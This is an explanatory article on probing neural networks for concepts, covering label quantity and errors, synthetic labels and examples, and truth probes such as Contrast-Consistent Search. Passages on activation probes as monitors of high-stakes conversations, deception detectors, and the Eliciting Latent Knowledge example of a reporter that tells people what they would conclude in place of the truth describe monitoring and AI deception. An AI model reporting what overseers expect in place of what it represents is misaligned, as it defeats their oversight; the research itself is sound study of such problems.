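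For concepts related to the network's task, accuracy rose quickly and began to level off at around 200 examples. With 250, the probes reached on average 97.3 percent of their best measured accuracy. If the best was 90 percent, 250 examples would give 87.6 percent. This comparison slightly overstates how well small datasets perform, because guessing already gives 50 percent and the largest datasets had only about 1,000 examples. Still, labelling four times as much data raises accuracy by only two or three percentage points.

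Concepts unrelated to the task, such as the pole under a traffic sign, needed more examples and gave clearly worse results. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that networks tend not to keep such information because it does not help with the task. Accuracy rose slightly when they enlarged the train and traffic-sign networks, even though each probe then had many more activations to sort through. It also did not fall when the probing examples came from the network's own training images, so researchers may be able to label existing images instead of collecting new ones.

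### Random and systematic errors

In the same experiments, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues flipped a random 20 percent of the training labels, and accuracy fell by 9.3 percent relative to clean labels. Accuracy fell much faster when more than 30 percent of the labels were wrong. The formula for random errors given earlier explains why the first errors have little effect. With 20 percent of the labels wrong in both groups, the difference of averages keeps its direction and shrinks to 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6 of its original length. At 40 percent, it shrinks to 0.2, and chance differences between the examples easily outweigh it.

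To compare this with the errors people actually make, they picked 11 of CUB's attributes at random and relabelled up to 2,000 photographs for each, counting an attribute as present only if it was visible in the picture. By this standard, 18.2 percent of the original labels were wrong, and 93.4 percent of the errors were attributes marked present when they were absent. The counts in the paper's appendix add up to an error rate of about one in three for "present" labels and less than 3 percent for "absent" labels. For "white crown", 259 of 500 "present" labels were wrong, so if a researcher had collected these photographs as examples of white crowns, more than half would have shown birds without a visible one.

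Training on the original labels lowered accuracy by 13.1 percent, more than the random flips did, although slightly fewer labels were wrong. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 9.3 percent drop from random flips is an average over all eight networks and the 13.1 percent is for the bird network alone. The paper also describes using the original labels for both training and testing, so a correct answer counts as a mistake when the test label is wrong. Still, there are good reasons to expect one-sided errors to do more harm than random ones.

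One is that they move the probe's cut-off. In the relabelled sample, workers had marked an attribute as present in 25 percent of the photographs that lacked it and missed it in 4 percent of those that had it. Suppose that p is the true chance that a given photograph shows the attribute. The chance that its label is "present" is then

0.96p + 0.25(1 − p)

This passes one half at p = 0.35, so a probe that learns from these labels will predict "present" for photographs with p between 0.35 and 0.5, which probably lack the attribute. With random flips of 20 percent, the formula is 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), which passes one half at p = 0.5, the correct cut-off. A shifted cut-off lowers accuracy but not AUC, which depends only on the ranking. A few hundred clean labels are enough to correct the cut-off.

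Errors that have something in common, like the stripes missed in dark photographs, do more lasting damage, because they turn the concept vector. Suppose that a share *a* of the "present" labels is wrong, that the "absent" labels are all correct, and that the wrongly labelled examples have average activations μₑ. The difference of averages is then

(1 − a)(μ₊ − μ₋) + a(μₑ − μ₋)

If the errors are a random sample of the examples without the concept, μₑ equals μ₋ and the second term is zero. Otherwise the vector also points towards whatever distinguishes the errors from other examples without the concept. In the earlier layer with two numbers, the averages were (4, 1) with the concept and (1, 1) without it. If a third of the "present" labels are wrong at random, the vector shrinks from (3, 0) to (2, 0). If the wrong ones are mostly pale-headed birds with an average of (1, 4), the vector becomes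 (2, 1), and the probe for white crowns also responds to pale heads.

SkinCon probably contains errors of this kind. In *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026) compared its labels on images of light and dark skin with the same disease. The odds that the dermatologist had marked redness were 0.17 times as high on dark skin as on light skin. If 80 percent of light-skinned patients with a disease had the label, only about 40 percent of dark-skinned patients with it would. Redness is harder to see on dark skin, where it often looks purple. Labels for raised spots and scaling, which do not depend on colour, showed no clear difference.

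A network trained on these labels reproduced the pattern on new images, with odds 0.25 times as high, although it was not given the patients' skin type. Li and colleagues then tested three automatic methods for finding wrong labels, using dermatologists' written captions for the same photographs as a reference. The methods had to find images where the caption mentions redness and SkinCon does not. They reached AUCs of 0.48, 0.63 and 0.65, while guessing from how often each disease has the label reached 0.72.

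Methods for finding label errors mostly look for labels that differ from a trained model's predictions. If the model has learned to overlook redness on dark skin, its predictions will match labels that wrongly omit it, so these methods will miss the errors. One method flagged "redness present" labels three to four times as often on dark skin as on light skin. Deleting the flagged labels could have widened the gap between dark and light skin.

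Li and colleagues could not confirm that the missing labels are mistakes. The captions did not mention redness more often for dark-skinned patients without the label, but that comparison used only 109 images, and the caption writers saw the same photographs and may have missed the same signs. Darker and lighter patients may also have had different stages of a disease. Redness is still the clearest case, because it is known to be hard to see on dark skin, which would lead to such a gap. The dataset also has more labels for dark and light patches on dark skin, and Li and colleagues think part of this difference is real. For redness, they propose changing the instructions so that annotators know what it looks like on dark skin.

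### Many concepts and rare ones

These results support using labelled data for a single concept. If the concept is common and matters to the network's task, 250 labels are enough, which take one person about 18 minutes at 4.3 seconds each. Three people could each label the full set in a combined time of less than an hour, then discuss the cases where they disagree. A researcher who only wants to know whether a bird classifier represents yellow bellies, for example, has no reason to look for a faster method.

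The sums change when a researcher wants to know what a network represents in general. The calculation below is an illustration with round assumptions, not a measurement. It uses Broden's 1,197 concepts as the list and 250 labels for each, half of them positive:

1,197 × 250 = 299,250 labels

This is a lot of work but not prohibitive, and it assumes that the positive examples are ready to hand. Usually someone has to find them. If a concept has base rate p, then finding 125 positive examples means checking about 125 ÷ p images. For a base rate of 0.5 percent, which Ramaswamy and colleagues give for dogs in ADE20K, that is

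125 ÷ 0.005 = 25,000 images

Only 19,733 images from ADE20K were available, and at this rate they contain about 99 dogs. Negative examples take no extra work to collect, because nearly every image checked is one.

| Task | Judgements | Time at 4.3 seconds each | Pay at a sixth of a cent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common concept | 250 | 18 minutes | under $1 |
| 1,197 common concepts | about 300,000 | about 360 hours | about $500 |
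| One concept with a base rate of 0.5% | 25,000 | 30 hours | about $40 |
| 1,197 such concepts | about 30 million | about 36,000 hours | about $50,000 |

The last row amounts to about 18 years of full-time work for one person. This estimate is deliberately pessimistic, because many Broden concepts are common and an annotator can label several concepts in one look at a picture, as CUB's 28 questions did for 312 attributes. But many other Broden concepts are much rarer than 0.5 percent. Even $50,000 is affordable for a large company, so for things that anyone can recognise, cost is a weaker objection to labelled data than it first appears. Errors are a stronger objection, because each label at these prices is one person's hurried opinion.

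Researchers can avoid most of the checking by searching for examples, as Kim and colleagues did when they took photographs of striped things from a search engine. They can also use a rough probe to rank unlabelled images and check only the top of the list. Both shortcuts save time but miss some examples. A search for "dog" returns mostly clear pictures of dogs, and a rough probe ranks dogs similar to its training examples highest, so a small dog in the corner of a living room stays unlabelled.

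Labelling by specialists is still expensive. Even at ten seconds per picture, a dermatologist would need about 90 hours to label one SkinCon concept, burrows, provided that enough pictures exist. Sinha and Zhang note that some newer bottleneck models save this labour by taking their labels from language models.

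## Datasets labelled or written by other models

Researchers can have another model label examples instead of paying a dermatologist for 90 hours of labelling. Some have the model label real examples, while others have it write or draw the examples too. Both approaches produce synthetic probing data.

### Labels from an image-text model

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, removed the human annotator from the bottleneck models that Koh and colleagues had built for birds. Their method needs a trained image network, its training images and the class names. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, supplies the concepts, and CLIP supplies the labels. CLIP consists of an image network and a text network that OpenAI trained together on captioned pictures, so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar vectors.

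1. Ask GPT-3 for the features that matter most for recognising each class, the things people usually see around it, and the broader categories it belongs to.
2. Delete concepts that are longer than 30 characters, that nearly repeat a class name or another concept, or that CLIP hardly finds in the training images.
3. Score every training image for every remaining concept with CLIP.
4. Add a layer with one unit per concept to the network, and train it so that each unit's activations follow CLIP's scores. Drop the units that follow them poorly.
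5. Train a final layer that predicts each class from only 25 to 35 of these units.

The score in step 3 is the product of two vectors:

P = E_I(x) · E_T(t)

Here E_I(x) is CLIP's vector for the image x, and E_T(t) is its vector for a text t such as "a red head". In step 4, Oikarinen and colleagues compare a unit's activations on all the training images with the scores P for its concept. They rescale both lists to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, cube every entry, and compute the cosine similarity. Cubing turns 3 into 27 but leaves 1 unchanged, so the images that show the concept most clearly count most. They drop a unit if the similarity is below 0.45.

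Their largest model used 4,505 concepts to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million images. It got 72.0 percent right, against 76.1 percent for a standard network. On CUB it got 74.3 percent right, against 76.7 percent, without using any of CUB's concept labels. The process took between a few minutes and 20 hours on one graphics processor. Paying people a sixth of a cent per label to label a million images for 4,505 concepts would have cost about $7.5 million.

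The saving depends on how well CLIP handles the subject. For medical images, Oikarinen and colleagues still recommend manual labels where they exist. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies a similar method to chest X-rays that had no concept labels. OpenAI's GPT-4o proposed the concepts, and a version of CLIP trained on medical images scored them. An automatic procedure then split each concept's scores into a high group, labelled "present", and a low group, labelled "absent". This split always labels some images "present", even if the concept appears in none of them. The filters offer little protection, because all except a length limit rely on the same medical CLIP that supplies the labels.

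### Agreement with manual labels

A label-free model can classify birds correctly even if its "red head" unit responds to something else. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026) therefore checked the models' concepts against manual labels in three datasets: Shapes3D (computer-drawn objects in coloured rooms, 42 concepts), CelebA (faces of celebrities, 39 concepts) and CUB (birds, 112 concepts). All the models received each dataset's own concept names, so any disagreement with the manual labels came from the labelling and not from the choice of concepts.

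The models used as annotators were CLIP, Grounding DINO (which locates things described in words) and LLaVA-Phi3 (a small model that answers questions about images). The table gives their precision (how often their labels were right) and recall (the share of the manual labels they reproduced).

| Annotator | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
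| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The annotators did worst on concepts that are easy for people, such as "red floor" and "cube shaped object". Debole and colleagues suspect that the drawings differ too much from the photographs these models were trained on. All three annotators are also weak by the standards of late 2026, so I would not rely much on the exact figures for coloured cubes today. Debole and colleagues acknowledge that larger models might do better, but those cost more to run.

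The CUB figures may overstate how well LLaVA-Phi3 labels photographs. CUB's labels describe the species, not the individual photograph, so an annotator who used only the photograph should disagree with them fairly often. The script that prompts LLaVA-Phi3 has a field for the image's class. If the prompt included the species, the model could have answered from general knowledge about birds instead of from the photograph.

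Debole and colleagues then trained bottleneck models on these labels. The table compares a standard model, trained on manual labels, with the label-free method. The class score is F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for perfect predictions.

| Dataset | Class score, manual labels | Class score, label-free | Concept AUC, manual labels | Concept AUC, label-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
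| CelebA | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| CUB | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.25 |

The label-free models predicted the classes about as well, but their concepts were far worse. An AUC below 0.5 is worse than guessing, and Debole and colleagues do not explain it, so the numbers are useful only for comparisons within the study. The researchers also switched off the filters that drop poorly represented concepts, which put the label-free method at a disadvantage. The filters might have removed many of the bad units.

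Correct predictions can rest on poor concepts because the concept units output graded numbers rather than a yes or no, and the final layer can use any pattern in those numbers that separates the classes. This is called leakage. Debole and colleagues measured it by predicting the class from the concepts that should help least, adding the others step by step, and comparing the results with predictions from the manual labels. On CelebA, where the task was to tell men from women, leakage on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.53 for the label-free model, 0.99 for the one trained on LLaVA-Phi3's answers, and 0.41 even with manual labels. Better labels do not reliably reduce leakage. LLaVA-Phi3's labels for CelebA were more accurate than CLIP's, yet the model trained on them leaked more, and on CUB the model with manual labels leaked more (0.10) than the label-free one (0.01).

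Using the datasets' own concept names also avoided a problem that the models have in practice, which is that their vocabularies can include concepts that are irrelevant to the images or can't be seen in them. The published bird vocabularies of three such methods include "A Mohs hardness of 10", "Loud, rasping voice" and "A trackpad or mouse", all of which survived filtering. CLIP returns a score for any text, so it scores a photograph for a rasping voice even though a photograph can't show one.

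### Examples written by a language model

With text, a model can supply the examples as well as the labels. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues did this in *What are They Thinking?* (2026) for four concepts: ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. Their main worry was label leakage, meaning that something other than the concept reveals the label. For example, if all the ambitious sentences were long and cheerful, a probe could learn to detect long, cheerful sentences instead of ambition.

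To prevent this, they took 30,000 passages of one to three sentences from old books and used them as templates. GPT-4o imitated each template twice, once with the concept and once without. In one template, a woman says firmly that she wants the girls to understand something. In the version with ambition, a man announces that he is aiming for a million followers, and in the version without it, a woman posts that her followers need to see something. They also changed the setting every five examples, from sport to politics to music, and removed pairs that named the concept or a close synonym.

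GPT-4o did not always write what the prompt asked for, so a second prompt had it label every example again. Abdelwahab and colleagues kept only pairs whose two halves got opposite labels. They checked the labelling prompt against manual labels:

| Concept | Examples in the dataset | Manual labels for the check | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 11,854 | 360 | 98% |
| Envy | 15,350 | 471 | 93% |
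| Investigation | 8,296 | 500 | 92% |
| Democracy | 10,270 | 600 | 92% |

These rates are probably optimistic. The group revised the prompt until the model's labels matched more than 90 percent of the manual labels, so the manual labels were no longer an independent test. For ambition and envy, four annotators labelled each example, and the group dropped examples on which the annotators were too divided or unsure. The other two concepts had only one annotator, and all the annotators were students.

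The probes reached about 90 percent accuracy. For ambition, the best result in the table for Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, was 92 percent, but a probe on the average of the model's input vectors, before any layer had processed them, reached 87 percent. Each word's input vector is the same in every context, so the average mostly reflects which words the passage contains. Abdelwahab and colleagues conclude that simple averaging can reveal a concept in a short text. Another explanation is that the ambitious passages share words, such as "aim" and "milestone", that the word filter missed. The control tests, which scrambled the labels or the input, cannot separate these explanations, because scrambling destroys the clues from both the concept and the shared vocabulary.

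Longer texts give better evidence that the network's own processing matters. In 32-sentence stories where only two sentences showed ambition, the averages no longer worked. The score from a probe on the activations at the latest word still rose at those two sentences and fell afterwards. But a language model wrote these stories too, so the experiment does not show how well the probes would work on human writing.

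Other researchers have the network under study write the examples. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues start from the name and a short description of a character trait, such as "sycophancy". A language model turns the description into questions and pairs of opposing instructions, and the network answers the questions under both. Another model rates how strongly each answer shows the trait. The concept vector is the difference between the network's average activations for the two sets of answers, and steering with it makes the trait stronger. Using the network's own answers avoids a mismatch with another model's style, but the vector may partly represent obeying an instruction to flatter rather than flattery.

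A text-to-image model can generate the probing examples for image networks. MAIA (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) is an agent built on a vision-language model. It forms a hypothesis about what a unit responds to, uses a text-to-image model to generate test images, measures the unit's activations and revises the hypothesis. It can also edit an image to change one thing at a time, which produces contrast pairs that would be hard to photograph. The agent can test only the hypotheses it generates, and an image that doesn't match its prompt can lead it to a wrong conclusion.

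Generated text now also serves to compare probes with sparse autoencoders, as in the benchmark AxBench, and to train detectors of deception.

### From synthetic to natural text

Experiments are needed to tell whether a probe trained on generated text works on human text. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, looked for conversations in which a language model's answer could have serious consequences. When they asked GPT-4o directly for examples, the results relied on a few telltale words. They then had it generate situations first and write messages for each in different tones, lengths and languages. They also used a classifier based only on which words occur, not their order, to find and remove examples whose label could be guessed from words like "trivial".

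Probes trained on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to detect high-stakes conversations had an average AUC above 0.91 on six other datasets, which means much of what they learned carried over. Five of these datasets were natural, including medical notes and chatbot conversations. The probes were still not accurate enough to serve as the only monitor. With a threshold that flags 1 percent of harmless conversations, the best probe caught 43 percent of the high-stakes ones. If 100 of 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, it would find 43 of them and raise 99 false alarms.

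Giveaway words also remained after the filtering. The probe flagged a message from someone who had picked up a food delivery through an emergency exit, but stopped flagging it when McKenzie and colleagues deleted the word "emergency". Phrases like "minor wound" sometimes made the probe less likely to flag serious situations.

Adding 32 real labelled examples from the kind of conversation in question improved the probes considerably. Even with 256 real examples, training on the synthetic data first gave better results than training on the real data alone.

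Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured the gap for three concepts: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations from either a definition of the concept or a definition plus a description of the test conversations. The table gives the range of AUCs across the four language models, with 590 examples from each, for probes on Google's Gemma-3-27B.

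| Concept | Definition only | With description of the test conversations | Probe trained on real examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.84–0.90 | 0.93–0.95 | 0.98 |
| Harmful | 0.87–0.89 | 0.86–0.91 | at least 0.98 |
| Follows the instruction | 0.67–0.79 | 0.71–0.93 | 0.98 |

The last column shows that the activations contain the information, so the shortfall comes from the synthetic data. Adding more synthetic examples does not remove it. When Llama-3.3-70B wrote the examples from only a definition, the AUC for following instructions fell from 0.78 with 80 examples to 0.71 with 590, perhaps because the probe learned patterns specific to Llama's writing. Even the results in the first column benefited somewhat from real data, because Checkervarty used labelled examples from the same sources as the test conversations to decide when to stop training.

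For the other two concepts, 80 examples were nearly as good as 590. The difference lies in how well one kind of example prepares a probe for another. A reply can fail to follow an instruction by refusing without reason, by contradicting a document, or by repeating an earlier answer, and a probe that has learned to detect refusals may miss the contradictions. Checkervarty trained probes on one kind of generated conversation and tested them on the other kinds. The AUC was 0.98 for high-stakes situations, 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for following instructions. From this figure, T, and the number of kinds, K, a simple formula estimates how many mixed examples do the work of one example of the right kind:

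R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

For following instructions, with six kinds, the formula gives R = 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.2 = 3, while the measured value was about 5. For high-stakes situations, with four kinds, it gives 1.1, and the measured value was about 1. The formula is rough, but it needs only generated examples, so researchers can use it before they have any real ones. They still have to list the kinds themselves, and they may forget one, such as replies that contradict a document, just as they might forget negation in the city sentences.

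With real conversations, the same transfer test gave lower AUCs of 0.87, 0.75 and 0.59. Part of the difference may come from smaller samples. It may also arise because generated conversations of different kinds resemble each other more than real ones do, in which case testing on generated text makes a probe look more general than it is.

Even on natural text, a test can miss a probe's errors if the same model labelled the training and test data. McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o to label both, and they acknowledge that their probes may have learned to reproduce its use of the label "high-stakes" instead of a broader concept. If GPT-4o rates financial losses too low, for example, the probe will learn to do the same, and the test will count this as correct. In their manual checks, people's labels agreed substantially with GPT-4o's, sometimes more than two people's labels agreed with each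 other, so a gross error is unlikely. The test sets also left out conversations that GPT-4o labelled as ambiguous, which are the hardest to classify. For harmful replies and following instructions, Checkervarty kept an example only if two model judges agreed with its intended label, and 30 to 40 percent of the examples were also checked manually. This is safer, though two language models can make the same mistake.

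### What the saving consists of

Manual checks reduce the human time saved by using synthetic labels. For the concept of ambition, Abdelwahab and colleagues had four annotators who each made 397 judgements. The total of 1,588 is about six times the 250 labels that are enough to probe an image network for a common concept. Texts may need more labels than images, and the group also got nearly 12,000 examples that it could reuse on seven language models. Still, a researcher who wants one probe for a common concept may need more human time to check synthetic labels than to label real examples.

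Using a language model saves much more work when the concept is rare, because the model can write positive examples on request and nobody has to search thousands of real examples for the few positive ones. It can also write sentences that contain "not", or place the same concept in a hospital, a courtroom and a kitchen. Synthetic data can therefore cover situations missing from a collection of real examples, as long as someone asks for them.

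Using other models to label or write datasets does less to improve the list of concepts. Sinha and Zhang still count bottleneck models with labels from language models as supervised, because the concepts are fixed before training. McKenzie and colleagues warn that monitoring with probes leaves blind spots wherever nobody thought of a relevant concept. A language model can suggest thousands of concepts, including some that a person would forget. It might mention an angler's hands, for example, if asked what people usually see around a fish. But its suggestions come from general knowledge about fish, not from the network that researchers want to explain.

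Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, tried to get the concepts from the images instead. Their method needs neither class names nor concept labels. A model that can see images, Qwen3-VL-8B, writes 16 descriptions of each picture, and CLIP scores how well each description picks out its own picture from a batch of 1,300:

score = log (match with its own picture ÷ sum of its matches with all pictures in the batch)

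A description that fits all 1,300 pictures equally well, such as "natural lighting", gets a share of only 1/1,300. The method then trains the writer to produce descriptions more like its high-scoring ones than its low-scoring ones. It repeats this process ten times, and the full run took 176 hours of processor time. A simple classifier using the resulting concepts beat the best of four earlier methods by an average of 7.4 percentage points across eight datasets. These datasets included galaxies and medical scans, although the writer had been trained only on wildlife photographs.

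The method also found a concept that nobody had requested. In a collection of skin images, coloured patches appear beside many harmless lesions, and a classifier can learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion is harmless. The writer produced phrases like "orange circular marker" without any hint about patches. Xiang and colleagues removed the images that matched these concepts and retrained the classifier. Pasting a patch into images of malignant lesions that the classifier had labelled correctly made it wrong in 74.9 percent of cases before retraining and 59.9 percent after. However, they picked out the relevant concepts using a record of which images came from the collection with patches. Without that record, a researcher would have had to notice the patch concepts in a long list of others.

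S²COPE can reward a description only if its writer model produces it and CLIP can match it to a picture. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge both limits and expect stronger models to relax them. Stronger models will have larger vocabularies, but that does not help with a pattern for which no word exists. Oikarinen and colleagues had earlier encountered a mild version of this problem with two snake species whose markings are hard to describe. The concepts also come from the images, so they may include many features that a given network ignores and leave out patterns that it uses.

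Synthetic data makes labels cheaper and covers more concepts, though only those the generating model can name. It does not supply ground truth where people have none. A language model can label "There was once life on Mars" as true or false, but its label is another guess, and a probe trained on such labels would learn to reproduce the guesses.

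## Probing for truth when people do not know the answer

When people do not know whether a statement is true, one possible approach is to train a probe on statements whose truth they do know and then apply it to the unknown one. This works only if the network represents truth in much the same way for both kinds of statement. For example, a direction found with sentences about Paris would also have to distinguish true from false sentences about Mars.

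### Training on easy statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) introduced one of the first such probes in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), the probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers that took as input the activations of two language models, each with about 7 billion parameters. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning the vocabulary of one topic.

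The probe was accurate, but *Truth is Universal* (2024) points out that its training statements were all affirmative. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested the probe on statements containing "not", and it failed. They concluded that it had learned something that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

Marks and Tegmark found that the problem depends on the layer and on the size of the model. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, plain and negated city sentences separate into true and false along opposite directions. These directions become perpendicular further on and line up in later layers. Sentences of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separate along opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model but along the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter one. *Probing the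 Geometry of Truth* (2025) likewise suggests that failures on negation have more to do with the language model than with the probe.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) is the most systematic recent test. It probed every layer of four models, and its main results concern a Llama model with 32 layers. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on plain city sentences was almost perfect on other plain city sentences, but its AUC on negated ones was about 0, meaning that it ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. The probe had therefore found a real feature, probably whether the city and the country belong together. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same sentences handled negation well.

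They then made the statements harder.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sums with one operation | City facts, negated facts and pairs of facts | 0.96 |
| Sums with two operations | Sums with three operations | below 0.65 |
| "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France", with two cities listed | The same with five cities listed | 0.57 |
| The version with five cities | The same | 0.82 |

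The first row is impressive because sums and cities have little in common except that some statements about them are true. The last two rows are the most damaging. A probe trained on the longer lists could detect the information, so it was there, but a probe trained on the shorter lists did hardly better than guessing. The poor result on long sums is harder to interpret because Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the model could do these sums, and a probe cannot detect an answer the model has not computed. All four models were also small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

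The truth direction also depends on the wording around a statement. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a city sentence made the direction almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. With the question, probes trained on sums with two operations, which had transferred weakly to city facts, reached an AUC of 0.96 on them. Researchers who want to read a model's assessment of a statement should therefore include a question asking for it in the prompt.

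Results are worse for a related task, predicting whether a model's own answer to a question is correct. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on one set of questions often fail on another, and that transfer is worse between probes whose directions are less similar.

### What people would say

Better transfer would not show whether the probe tracks truth, because in all these datasets a statement is true exactly when an informed person would call it true. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center, explains why this matters.

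Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show. People train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the first part's internal state. They train it on situations where they can tell the answer themselves. They want the reporter to be a direct translator, which reads off what the system represents about the diamond, but training might instead produce a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the camera would conclude. The two give the same answer in every case that people can label correctly. But if a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

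The same ambiguity arises with a linear probe. Suppose a layer has only two numbers. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second is 1 for statements most people would call true and −1 for all others.

| Statement | Activations | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | (1, 1) | true |
| Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. | (−1, −1) | false |
| The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. | (−1, 1) | not in the training data |

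Probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), which use only truth and only opinion respectively, both fit the training labels perfectly. They give different answers for the claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, which is false but which many people believe. The difference of averages is (2, 2), which weights truth and opinion equally, so its score for this claim is exactly 0. Adding more statements like the first two would not help separate truth from opinion, because the two match in those statements.

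If annotators share the misconception, the wrong probe fits their labels better. For example, five of ten training statements might be labelled "true" and five "false", with a popular error like the one about the Great Wall among those labelled "true". The probe for opinion still fits all ten labels, but the probe for truth fits only nine. The difference of averages becomes (1.6, 2), which classifies popular errors as true.

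A linear probe is far too simple to simulate a person, but it does not have to if the language model already represents what people would say. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) expect language models to represent the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people, because this helps to predict text from the internet.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer one explanation for why such a model would represent truth separately. True statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model that can tell them apart predicts the next words better. The researchers reproduced the effect in a one-layer model, which first memorised individual facts and only later separated true from false. If truth directions arise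 this way, a model could represent a mistake as true when otherwise reliable texts repeat it.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses a worst-case argument to show that good labels on easy questions do not guarantee a truth probe. It does not show how often training produces the wrong probe. Choosing labels is also difficult because, as Farquhar and colleagues note, the target is what the model knows, and nobody has a well-defined procedure for labelling that. By "knowledge" they mean only information about the world that is encoded in the model and leads to successful predictions.

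### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without truth labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), uses the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It turns each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".

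1. Run both versions through the language model and record the activations.
2. Subtract the average of all "Yes" activations from each "Yes" version, and likewise for "No". This removes most of what comes from the final word itself.
3. Train a linear probe that assigns each version a probability of being true. Call these p₊ for "Yes" and p₋ for "No".
4. Adjust the probe to make the sum of two losses as small as possible.

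consistency loss = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]²

confidence loss = [the smaller of p₊ and p₋]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the confidence loss is zero when one of them is 0. The table gives the losses for the question about cats under four possible probes.

| p₊ | p₋ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.05 |
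| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | (0.2 − 0.1)² = 0.01 | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.05 |

The method needs both losses because a probe could bring the consistency loss to zero by always giving 0.5, and the confidence loss to zero by always giving 0. To answer a question, the method averages p₊ and 1 − p₋. In the first row, the average of 0.9 and 0.8 is 0.85, so the answer is "yes".

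In the last row, the answer is "no" and the loss is the same. The losses can therefore separate the answers into two groups but cannot show which group is the true one. Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy on the test questions. This uses the correct answers, but only to make a single choice between two options. They also describe how one could in principle make that choice using statements joined by "and".

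On ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time without using labels, averaged over five language models. Asking the models directly gave 67.2 percent, after a correction that made half the answers "yes". A probe trained with labels reached 83.7 percent, more than 12 points above CCS.

When a series of wrongly answered questions came before the real one, the accuracy of the answers given by the model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while that of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. Here the activations seem to hold the right answer while the output is wrong. However, Burns and colleagues add that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the unfamiliar format rather than the false answers may have lowered its accuracy. They did not test CCS on models that actively deceive.

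CCS still requires human work. Someone has to supply questions with exactly two opposite answers and write prompts around them, about nine per dataset in these experiments. The datasets also had equal numbers of examples for each answer, which nobody can arrange when the answers are unknown. The method applies only to concepts that can be expressed as a claim and its denial.

### Other features that satisfy the losses

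CCS depends on the idea that few features of a network other than truth are consistent under negation. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the losses do not single out truth. Any property that divides the questions into two groups defines a function h that is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, and a probe with p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h makes both losses zero.

consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

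confidence loss = [the smaller of h and 1 − h]² = 0

The property could be whether the question contains an even number of letters. A probe that answers "yes" to every such question and "no" to all the others has the lowest possible loss. Another theorem in the paper shows that, for any probe that is less than perfectly confident and any pattern of answers, there is another probe with the same loss that gives those answers. In the table above, for example, swapping 0.9 and 0.2 reverses the answer and leaves the sum at 0.05.

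The proof shows that these probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the activations may contain no direction that represents whether the number of letters is even. The probe that training finds depends on which features are most prominent in the activations, so the practical question is whether truth is usually the most prominent.

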